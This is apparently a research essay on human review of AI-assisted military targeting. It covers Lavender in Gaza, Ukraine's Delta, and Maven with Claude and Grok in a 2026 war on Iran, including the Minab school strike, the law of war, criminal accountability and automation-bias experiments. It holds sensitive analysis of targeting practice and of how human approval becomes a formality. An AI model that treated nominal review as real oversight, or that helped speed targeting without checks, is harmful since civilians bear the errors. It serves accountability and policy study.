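Part of the testimony suggests that the 20-second approvals, which look like automation bias, reflected a willingness to accept errors. One source defended using Lavender for junior militants because nobody had time to examine each of them in a war, so "you're willing to take the margin of error". An officer who knows that a tenth of the names are wrong and approves them anyway has accepted the errors, or has orders to accept them, and is not overestimating the software.

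Later reporting emphasizes those orders more. In December 2024 the New York Times described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Its reporters had reviewed military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The army acknowledged changing its rules but insisted that it obeyed the law. This evidence is stronger than the testimony about Lavender because it includes documents and a partial confirmation. The officers who spoke to +972 also said that commanders set the Lavender score at which a man became a target, and preferred to bomb junior militants at home because that was easier.

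Better review would not have prevented most of the deaths that such rules permit. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on suspected militants. Ten of the suspects are innocent, and each strike also kills five bystanders on average, so 510 civilians die. Perfect reviewers who stopped the ten mistaken strikes would save 60 of them. A stricter limit that cut the average to one bystander would save 400, even if the reviewers caught no mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the officers' 20-second reviews could matter less than the limit on civilian deaths in any campaign that allows many bystanders to be killed for each junior militant.

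The effects of the software and the rules are hard to separate, though. In 2014 and 2021 the Israeli air force ran out of targets in Gaza. A permissive rule for junior militants matters much more once an army has thousands of names to apply it to.

### Delta and the war in Ukraine

Delta, the Ukrainian defence ministry's battle-management system, combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and troops on one digital map. Avengers, AI software linked to Delta, searches drone video for vehicles, and in 2024 the ministry said it was identifying 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Another Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, matches reported targets with guns that can reach them. Palantir, the American company that makes the Maven software, also works for Ukraine. In 2023 its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Reuters that Palantir was responsible for most of the country's targeting. All these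 claims come from people who run or sell the systems.

The ministry's figure amounts to one identification every 50 seconds, which is faster than the first day's strikes on Iran. It is not a rate of attack, because the same lorry can appear in several videos and Ukrainian forces attack only some of what they find. Ukrainian officials say people decide on strikes, but they have published little about how many people check a mark on the map, how long the check takes or how often reviewers reject a mark. No group of insiders seems to have described Ukraine's practice as the six Israeli officers described Israel's.

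Review may still be easier at the Ukrainian front than in Gaza. A crew steering a small drone at a vehicle can often watch the vehicle until impact, much like the gunners in the Australian simulation, and few civilians remain in many of the areas where these crews fight. An officer who approves a man as a target in Gaza sees only a file. Ukrainian planners who choose targets far behind the front also work from files, so they lack this advantage.

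Crews also have to look for targets themselves because the software misses many of them. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer at Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His account comes from direct experience, but it covers missed targets and gives no figure for false ones.

### Maven's part in the war with Iran

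The US air campaign's own commander gave the figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the London think tank RUSI. Just Security writes that this was reportedly ten times as many as US forces could process before they had Maven.

*Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave to a House subcommittee in May, is the fullest official account. He credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets within weeks and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere he said the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims may concern different steps, such as finding an object in an image and coordinating a whole day's strikes, but only a process that takes hours gives people much time to review anything. Stanley said the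 question was no longer whether the technology works, but he gave no error rate and did not mention Minab.

Language models were also used, but accounts of their role are vague. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, describes Claude as an extra reasoning layer inside Maven. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said it had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran. The administration said this in a lawsuit while defending Musk's data centre, so it had a reason to stress the model's military value.

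Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. His statement describes a human in the loop, but not how carefully that person reviews the targets. Few people outside the armed forces seem to know. Leaders of the House defence committees could not say how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. One committee member, Rob Wittman, was still confident that a person was in the loop.

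Human review clearly matters in image recognition. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software may have improved since, but if it has not, an analyst with enough time should often be able to correct it.

### A threat warning in three seconds

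The best-documented benefit of AI in the war was in warning aircrews of Iranian threats, not in choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, described the warning tool to a Senate committee in May. People had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence to a crew. With AI "bots", a team of nine could convert it to a lower classification and deliver it in two or three seconds, according to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*.

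The advantage is plausible because a Reaper drone flies more than 100 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning delayed by that long may be useless. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft over 60 days, but he did not give a number or explain how analysts determined which aircraft would otherwise have been lost. By the time of his testimony, Iranian fire had brought down two US aircraft, an F-15E and an A-10.

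Much of the gain came from reducing human review, since Conley's team put people "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". Reduced review is easier to defend for warnings than for strikes. A false warning may send a crew on a detour, although a mistake in lowering the classification could expose a secret source. The example supports the claim that AI can protect soldiers, but it isn't an argument against a ban on AI-generated targets, because such a ban would not cover this tool.

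### One target every 86 seconds

A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each target depends on how many teams worked in parallel. Working around the clock, ten teams could spend about 14 minutes on each target, 50 teams 72 minutes, and 200 teams nearly five hours. The Pentagon has not published the number of teams, so these figures are only examples.

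Even knowing the right number of teams would give only the average time spent on each target. Fifty teams working around the clock have 72,000 minutes a day. If they spent five minutes on each of 800 familiar radar sites and missile bases, they would have 340 minutes for each of the other 200 targets. They could also have spent most of the day on a few sensitive targets and seconds on each of the rest.

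A strike count also omits the targets that reviewers turned down. If the teams examined 3,000 proposals and approved 1,000, the average review time per target falls from 72 minutes to 24.

The biggest uncertainty is when the review took place. In a letter to Hegseth dated 24 July and published by the U.S. Senate (2026), a senator described preselected lists of targets in the initial strikes. If 50 teams had worked eight hours a day for 30 days on the first 1,000 targets, a team could have spent 12 hours on each. In that case, the speed of the first day would reflect how quickly US forces could carry out planned attacks, and it would be weak evidence of how carefully anyone had reviewed them. The pace probably mattered more later in the campaign, when the prepared list ran down and staff had to find new targets while the fighting continued.

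*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks the time for review is "exceedingly small". He may be right, but the strike count isn't enough to show it.

An investigator could work out how long each review took from Maven's logs, if they record when each reviewer opened a file and made a decision. Duty rosters would show how many people worked each shift. To judge the quality of the reviews, the investigator would also need to know how many proposals people rejected or changed, the date of the newest image in each file, and which warnings appeared on the screen and who dismissed them. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file and rejects one target in five may be checking more effectively than one who spends an hour on each and never rejects any.

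### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

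The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). According to Just Security, the site also lost its watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public, markings for a sports pitch on the tarmac, and blue and pink walls. The school had been visible online for years. A reviewer with a recent satellite image and a few minutes would have had a good chance of noticing the school.

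President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March, a preliminary US inquiry had found American forces responsible, two officials told The Intercept (2026). One of them called it a "targeting error" caused by long-outdated coordinates supplied by another defence agency.

### Outdated data, ignored warnings or reliance on AI?

O'Connor lists three causes that press accounts give for the mistake: old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

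Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the school. Officials told several news organisations about it independently, and the satellite images fit their account. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used those records to set coordinates without checking a current image. It remains unclear what planners thought they were targeting. A person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the approved target was a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while in other accounts planners mistook the school for part of the naval base.

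The claim about ignored warnings comes from three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. They said senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. An analyst had reportedly questioned the building's label as early as 2019, according to the senator's July letter.

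If these accounts are accurate, the reviewers had enough information to question the target. An analyst had raised a doubt seven years before the strike, the database carried a warning, and the people with authority to stop the attack chose not to wait. The United States decided when the war would begin, but more time for each target would have helped only if someone had used it to obtain a new image. Commanders at Central Command reportedly disregarded a correct warning, whereas most experiments measure whether people follow a machine's wrong advice.

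Reliance on AI is the least certain cause. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing tools were to blame. The officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. Investigators had not yet finished their interviews, so later accounts that mention over-reliance on AI may rest on better information. But those accounts are also anonymous, and the Pentagon has not publicly attributed the strike to an AI mistake.

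People have made this kind of mistake without AI, and staff working from paper files could have sent a missile to Minab in the same way. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav military agency. The databases that should have revealed the error did not contain the embassy's new address.

AI could still have contributed. When software ranks a site highly, an old record can look newly confirmed, even if the software has only repeated the old label. A staff that could handle only 100 targets on the first day might also have left the building off its list, though a naval base on Iran's southern coast could well have been among the first 100. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that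 AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. On that view, asking whether a human or a machine made the mistake is too simple, because each can pass on the other's errors.

### What Palantir and Anthropic say

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Most of the evidence is in a report that the Pentagon has not released, which weakens that statement. The statement could also be narrowly true if Maven correctly displayed an incorrect record.

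Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in Minab, The Next Web reported. His uncertainty is believable, because a supplier may see little of how a customer uses its model for classified work, and Anthropic was by then in court with the Pentagon over its contract terms. Because he does not know Claude's role, his statement about the final decision describes how the system is supposed to work, and he cannot confirm what happened that day.

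In October, the retired general David Petraeus similarly said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Nobody prominent seems to dispute that a person approved the strike. In March, Democratic lawmakers had asked Hegseth more specifically whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, as Common Dreams reported.

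### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that it would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted findings to the command in April. In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth on 13 October to ask for a release date by the 26th. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Trump told Fox News he does not think "there can be a conclusive report".

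Outside critics warned Congress at a hearing in Washington on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning fits what insiders have said about Gaza and Minab, but it is an expert judgement and cannot replace records of what reviewers did.

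A routine damage assessment could have supplied some of those records. Analysts normally complete three stages after a notable strike. Within a week of the Minab strike, they had finished the first two, which establish what the weapon hit. In the third, analysts usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency go through all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said commanders had not ordered this stage by early July. One US official said the independent investigation replaced it, and that the report needed further work because the failures went back years. But one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at once. The same source said senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when CNN reported on an assessment that contradicted Trump's claim to have obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. That assessment came from a third-stage review, and the agency's director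 later lost his job.

The delay matters for review during the war as well as for blame afterwards. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from their interviews. Commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran in July therefore could not use those findings to avoid the same mistake.

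## Does human approval make AI-assisted force lawful and someone accountable for it?

A person approved the strike on the school in Minab, but that approval does not make the strike lawful or settle who should answer for it. Under international humanitarian law, the people who plan or decide on an attack must make certain judgements about it. An officer who approves an attack without making those judgements has not met this legal duty.

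### What the three duties require a commander to judge

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Before striking the barn near the river, the commander has to judge whether it holds a launcher. Judging whether a person is a lawful target is often harder than judging an object. Villar points out in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that civilians who join the fighting lose their protection only while they take part, so someone who carried ammunition for the enemy last week may be a protected civilian today.

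The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The commander has to estimate both and compare them, although they have no common unit. According to the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, the harm includes foreseeable indirect and cumulative effects on civilian infrastructure, such as a hospital losing power after a strike on a substation. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so a wrong forecast is not automatically a violation.

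The duty of precaution requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are military. The wording comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that neither the United States nor Israel has ratified. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, writes that the duty is probably part of customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty.

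Wolf interprets "feasible" as weighing the civilians a precaution would spare against its military disadvantages, such as delay. If 20 of every 100 proposed targets are civilian, a slower method that halves the errors spares 10 civilians per 100 targets. If one in 100 is civilian, the same method spares one civilian per 200 targets. The law might therefore require the delay in the first case but not in the second. An armed force that has never measured its system's error rate cannot make this comparison. When software relies on indirect signs, Wolf treats measuring that rate as the first possible precaution.

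### What a confidence score leaves out

Suppose the barn's score of 0.91 means that 91 of every 100 barns with that score hold a launcher. On Wednesday night, the ferries are about to carry 400 soldiers across the river, and a strike on the barn would probably kill two people in the grain depot. Many commanders would not consider those deaths excessive. By Friday, the division has crossed and the launcher has run out of rockets. The score is still 0.91 and a strike would still probably kill two people, but it would achieve almost nothing, so those deaths could be excessive.

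Adding more numbers would not solve the problem. Before software could rate the military advantage at 8 and the civilian harm at 3, someone would have to decide how many points a life is worth. *Deciding with AI Systems*, an essay from the Lieber Institute (2025), warns that users may overlook how much a system's probabilistic logic differs from legal reasoning. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical and objective. That change might help estimate blast damage, which has a right answer, but it would not provide an objective way to weigh soldiers against civilians.

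A score is more relevant to distinction, because soldiers have always relied on imperfect signs to identify targets. Wolf points out that even a uniform is only a proxy, since soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces. Lavender reportedly used much weaker signs, such as frequent changes of phone or membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. None of these makes a man a lawful target, though together they may make it more likely that he is one.

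Someone also has to decide how many signs are enough to put a person on the list. In one of Wolf's examples, people who match a profile completely are fighters 99% of the time, but only half of all fighters match it completely. With 1,000 fighters in a city, a list of complete matches would contain 500 fighters and about 5 civilians. Suppose the army lowers the threshold, and the new list is right only 90% of the time but contains 800 fighters, along with about 89 civilians. Whoever lowered the threshold accepted about 84 more civilians on the list in return for 300 more fighters, before any reviewer had seen a name. Wolf argues that the duty of precaution covers such choices as well as the final approval.

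### The argument that approval is a formality

According to Villar, software that turns raw data into ready-made target profiles removes the context a person needs to judge them. The person's approval becomes a "nominal input", but it still persuades the public that the attackers took care, creating a legitimacy that Villar calls illusory. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that officers who cannot see how unreliable the system's inferences are apply the law to a picture of events they cannot test.

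Having a person approve each strike may also have kept these tools out of much of the legal debate. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that the debate has focused more on autonomous weapons than on decision support. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argues that AI companies' promises not to build fully autonomous weapons divert attention from the targeting software they are helping to build.

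The argument is convincing for an officer who sees only a name, a score and a button. It is less convincing when applied to all software that proposes targets, because an officer with the original footage and an hour to study it can recover much of the context. Human analysts also give commanders finished target files, and few people would call every approval of those files meaningless. Villar exempts tools that only display information and does not call for a ban.

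Approving a target without reviewing it can breach the duty of precaution even if no civilian dies. If an officer approves forty targets this way and all forty turn out to be launchers, the officer still did not do everything feasible to check them. Such a breach would probably never come to light, because investigators have little reason to examine strikes that hit the right target.

### The reply that the law judges decisions

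Defenders of these tools answer that the legal test is whether a commander's decision was reasonable, whatever tools the staff used. An article in JUSTICE (2026), the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, makes this case for Israel. It describes a "Target Room" in which legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets, and says that only a commander can decide to use force. According to the article, the army uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and people check the results later. This account is hard to reconcile with the officers' descriptions of approving names in 20 seconds.

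The legal point is sound, but it doesn't excuse careless reliance on software. A commander who bombs a house on the word of an unvetted informer has not acted reasonably, and neither has one who does so on the output of an untested system. The JUSTICE article itself recommends that commanders know what data the system uses, how it weights them and where it is vulnerable.

Reviewing the tool alone would also miss much of the problem. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, because the problem is more how the army uses them. They add that Maven began as a video analysis tool and that operators later repurposed it for targeting, which a review of its original use might not cover.

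Whether a hurried decision was reasonable depends partly on who created the hurry. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot use lack of time for checking as an excuse if its own choice of AI shortened that time. But Wolf counts slower attacks as a military disadvantage that states may consider. Both views can be right. At the river, the enemy sets the nine-minute deadline because the launcher is about to leave. A headquarters that demands 50 approvals a day sets the deadline itself, and should have to show that the extra strikes were worth the extra mistakes.

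AI could also improve precautions. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks it could help armed forces improve their record, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* Assaad and Dorsey agree that this is possible if armed forces constrain the tools properly. Greipl, who wrote the Lieber Institute essay, suggests software that helps commanders manage their emotions, but doubts that time limits and similar safeguards would be enough. A system that looks for threatening movements may flag a disabled civilian as a threat if its training data didn't include that way of walking. A reviewer who shares the assumptions built into the system about how civilians move may not notice the mistake.

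### Could it be irresponsible to refuse useful AI?

Suppose an army's analysts include five civilian buildings in every 100 targets, and a program that compares the targets with recent satellite images and public maps would catch three of those five. A commander who refuses the program because it uses AI would be responsible for avoidable deaths.

The law gives this argument some support. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The committee wrote that commanders must direct their forces to "use available technical means to properly identify targets". Wolf also treats choosing a more accurate method as a possible precaution, and sees no inherent reason why AI must produce more false alarms than people. A commander would need a good reason to reject an AI method that proved more accurate.

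But the argument applies only to tools that armed forces have shown to be useful, and public accounts of recent wars contain almost no error rates. Also, the program in the example only removes targets from a list. A duty to identify targets properly gives little reason to use software that adds new ones, so a state could ban AI-generated targets and still require AI checks on the targets its analysts choose. This supports the argument in *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) for judging particular systems instead of AI as a whole.

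In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024), who sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI, opposes relying on AI to identify, select or engage targets. She considers AI's flaws permanent and fears that it will worsen civilian suffering. Human analysts have permanent flaws too, so the strength of this argument depends on whether targeting with AI kills more civilians than targeting without it.

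Another moral argument for prohibition applies however accurate the software is. If an army kills a man because he fits a statistical profile and the reviewer checks only his sex, nobody has considered him as an individual before deciding to kill him. A critic can reply that artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, and that a family in a wrongly bombed house is no better off because an analyst thought about them first. The argument has some force against software that lists named men, but very little against software that looks for launchers.

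### Who is responsible when the advice is wrong?

Suppose the barn held a farming family and no launcher, and the strike killed them. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so their relatives need not identify a guilty officer to show that the state broke the law. Attributing the strike to the state is simpler here than with an autonomous weapon, because a person ordered it. Even for hypothetical weapons that rewrite their own rules, *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) suggests treating the weapon much like an organ of the state that fielded it.

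The law on state responsibility covers the case, but enforcing it is difficult. The state may still argue that it made an honest and reasonable mistake, and the relatives may have no court that can hear their claim. Human Rights Watch warns that secrecy and opaque software make it harder for victims to get redress. The JUSTICE article acknowledges that investigations may suffer if a system can't explain its output.

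Criminal responsibility is different because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. An analyst who saw children on the video and approved the strike anyway could be guilty under existing law, but one who carefully relied on a well-tested detector has probably committed no crime. The same gap exists without AI, since an analyst misled by a trusted colleague would not have committed a crime either.

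The harder case is an officer who approves names from a list known to be 10% wrong. For each name, the officer can truthfully claim to have believed the man was probably a fighter. But if the errors are independent, the chance that 100 approvals contain no mistake is less than one in 30,000. The officer therefore knows that the practice will kill civilians, but not which strikes will. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent, or awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. It is unclear how the court's judges would apply that to a list of names.

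This gap grows when several people share the work. One officer sets the threshold, another accepts the test results, and a third allows 20 seconds to review each name. Each may have a plausible defence even though their combined choices made the deaths almost certain.

Commanders are responsible for their own orders, and also for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Assaad and Dorsey stress that this command responsibility persists whatever technology a force uses. But it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, so if the subordinate is innocent, the commander may not be liable under this rule.

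In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose closing the gap by having courts treat the software as a "digital subordinate". Developers, procurement officers and operators could then also be liable as commanders. They would also hold people liable as accessories for knowingly relying on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They reject strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault, and think courts can adapt existing rules, so entirely new ones aren't needed.

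Their proposal works best for a commander who chose the threshold, heard complaints about errors and could have stopped using the system. It fits developers poorly, because they command no troops and may not know how a customer uses their product. A developer who hides failed tests is more blameworthy, but existing rules on accessories could cover such a developer if they knew the software was contributing to crimes. Judges may also refuse to call a program a subordinate, because the International Criminal Court's statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

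### More destruction without any mistakes

Shany and Shereshevsky worry about lawful strikes. As Shereshevsky explains, the law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armed forces have left many of these targets alone for moral or practical reasons, and also because they lacked capacity. With 50 new targets a day instead of 100 a year, an army can come much closer to destroying every target the law allows it to attack.

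Proportionality does little to prevent this because commanders apply it to each attack separately. Suppose each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and the target is important enough that this is not excessive. Increasing the number of strikes from 100 to 5,000 would raise the expected civilian deaths from 100 to 5,000. Flawless reviewers would still approve every strike because each one is lawful. The argument therefore supports limits on use even where oversight works. To reduce the total, the army would need a rule that applies before individual review, such as a cap on the number of strikes or a restriction on which targets the software may look for.

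Proportionality may limit the total a little. Killing one more junior fighter probably brings less military advantage after thousands have died, so a conscientious commander should reject more of the later strikes. But the advantage may fall too gradually for anyone to notice from one strike to the next.

The freedom to spare a lawful target also matters morally. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running while holding up his trousers. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if they obey the rules of war better than people do. In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, they emphasise the choice to spare a lawful target. With decision support, a person can still refuse to attack, so the argument applies less directly. But an officer who sees only a name and a score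 would not see the kind of detail that might lead them to spare someone, as Orwell did.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that nobody knows whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without the software. Bombers devastated whole cities in the Second World War without it. Hiring more analysts or buying more drones would also produce more targets, so the argument is about the number of targets and applies to AI because AI increases that number so much. Finding more targets is not always bad. If Ukraine finds more Russian guns in empty fields, few civilians die and some towns may be safer. The case for restraint is much stronger in a crowded city, especially when most of the targets are junior fighters.

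### Would a stricter proportionality rule help?

Shany and Shereshevsky explore tightening the proportionality rule for AI-assisted strikes as one response. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets.

A threshold would prevent some of the worst strikes but might barely affect the total. If the limit were three civilian deaths per strike, all 5,000 strikes in the example would stay below it, and 5,000 civilians would still die. Officers might also treat the number as an allowance. The US military once required higher-level approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians, but had dropped these cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018. A presumption of illegality would be stricter, because a strike above the threshold would count as unlawful unless the attacker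 could justify it, and a senior officer's approval would not be enough. But the attacker would produce the estimates of civilian deaths, possibly with the same software.

Restricting AI-assisted strikes to high-value targets would limit the number of strikes more directly. If only 200 of the 5,000 targets qualified, expected deaths would fall to 200 at one death per strike. Even if commanders accepted ten deaths per strike because the targets were more important, the total would be 2,000. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define, and an army that wanted more strikes could describe squad leaders as commanders.

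Shereshevsky also warns that stricter rules could encourage defenders to hide more fighters and weapons among civilians. If the limit were three civilian deaths, four civilians beside a launcher could protect it from an AI-assisted strike. The attacker could still strike it under the ordinary rule if analysts had found it without AI. That reduces the incentive to use civilians as shields but creates a loophole, because software could tip off an analyst who then claims to have found the launcher independently. An army that kept honest records could apply the stricter rule to itself, but outsiders would find compliance about as hard to check as compliance with a ban.

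## Which measures make human review effective?

Officers have a legal duty to check targets, but they may do it worse when the software is usually right. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which participants looked for a perfect letter T among ten similar shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the supposed T, and the researchers varied its accuracy from 50% to 95%. Participants noticed fewer of its mistakes when it was very accurate. They also caught wrongly placed boxes much more easily than missed targets, because finding a missed T means searching the whole picture.

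A flight-simulation experiment suggests that people also become less alert when software performs consistently. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel while software monitored for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people missed far more of the software's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it alternated between low and high. When monitoring for malfunctions was their only task, they detected failures well at any level of reliability.

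Giving reviewers no other duties may not prevent automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found it even when people had only one task, typically one that involved diagnosis and hard-to-check advice. Approving a target may carry the same risk because it is more like diagnosis than like monitoring a gauge.

A more accurate tool can be safer even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one tool writes 97 sound plans out of 100, and its reviewer catches half of the bad ones, letting 1.5 through on average. Another tool writes 70 sound plans, and its more alert reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones, letting 6 through. The first tool would be safer even without a reviewer, because only 3 bad plans would get through. These catch rates are invented, but *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support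 in Nursing* reports a similar result from a simulation of clinicians. When the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, clinicians relied on it slightly more, but their predicted error rates fell from 21–41% to below 10%.

The advantage disappears if a headquarters uses the better tool to write four times as many plans, because 6 bad ones then get through. It also depends on the tool staying accurate. If enemy decoys or unfamiliar terrain cut its accuracy to 70% and the reviewer still catches only half of the mistakes, 15 bad plans out of 100 get through.

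### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the US Army and Navy used two similar air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can identify an aircraft on radar, recommend a shot for a person to approve, or fire unless someone stops them, but the two services have taught their crews to treat them very differently.

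During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recounts that two were the crew of a British Tornado returning from a mission on 23 March. A Pentagon advisory board later blamed a series of human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays, software and procedures.

Army guidance had made automatic engagement the Patriot's default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The crews could have refused, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

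The Navy puts more weight on human decisions. Several sailors help to identify each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the automatic functions are on. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had identified the climbing airliner correctly, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

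Kahn and colleagues illustrate the Navy's sceptical training with a manual that warns of faulty identification equipment. The manual dates from 1991, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned. It also tells sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct identification signal does not arrive.

The Patriot crews accepted a wrong identification, while the Vincennes crew disregarded a correct one. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in software development and purchasing contributed to both cases. It also describes an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time. Specialists had already written a fix but did not prioritize it because they doubted crews would leave the computer on that long. More careful operators could not have solved that problem without better contact with the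 developers.

After these accidents, engineers could at least trace what the software had done, because both systems follow fixed rules. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cautions that machine-learning systems do not work this way.

### Which measures have researchers tested on military users?

Most of the evidence for particular safeguards comes from medicine, aviation and experiments with civilians:

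| Measure | Tests on military users | Evidence from elsewhere | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with known errors | No controlled test known | People check more, but bias remains | None during operations |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Common in experiments, but not compared with the reverse order | Preliminary evidence of less over-reliance | High |
| Showing sources and uncertainty | Israeli strike approvals | Transparency helped, confidence figures did not | Some reading time |
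| Independent second review | None known | Teams show automation bias too | Small if reviewers work in parallel |
| Limits on approvals | None known | Mixed results on workload | High |
| Logs | None known | Established practice in safety reporting | Small |
| Named responsibility | None known | Limited support | Small |
| Practice without AI | None known | Accident investigations in aviation | None during operations |

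### Training with known errors

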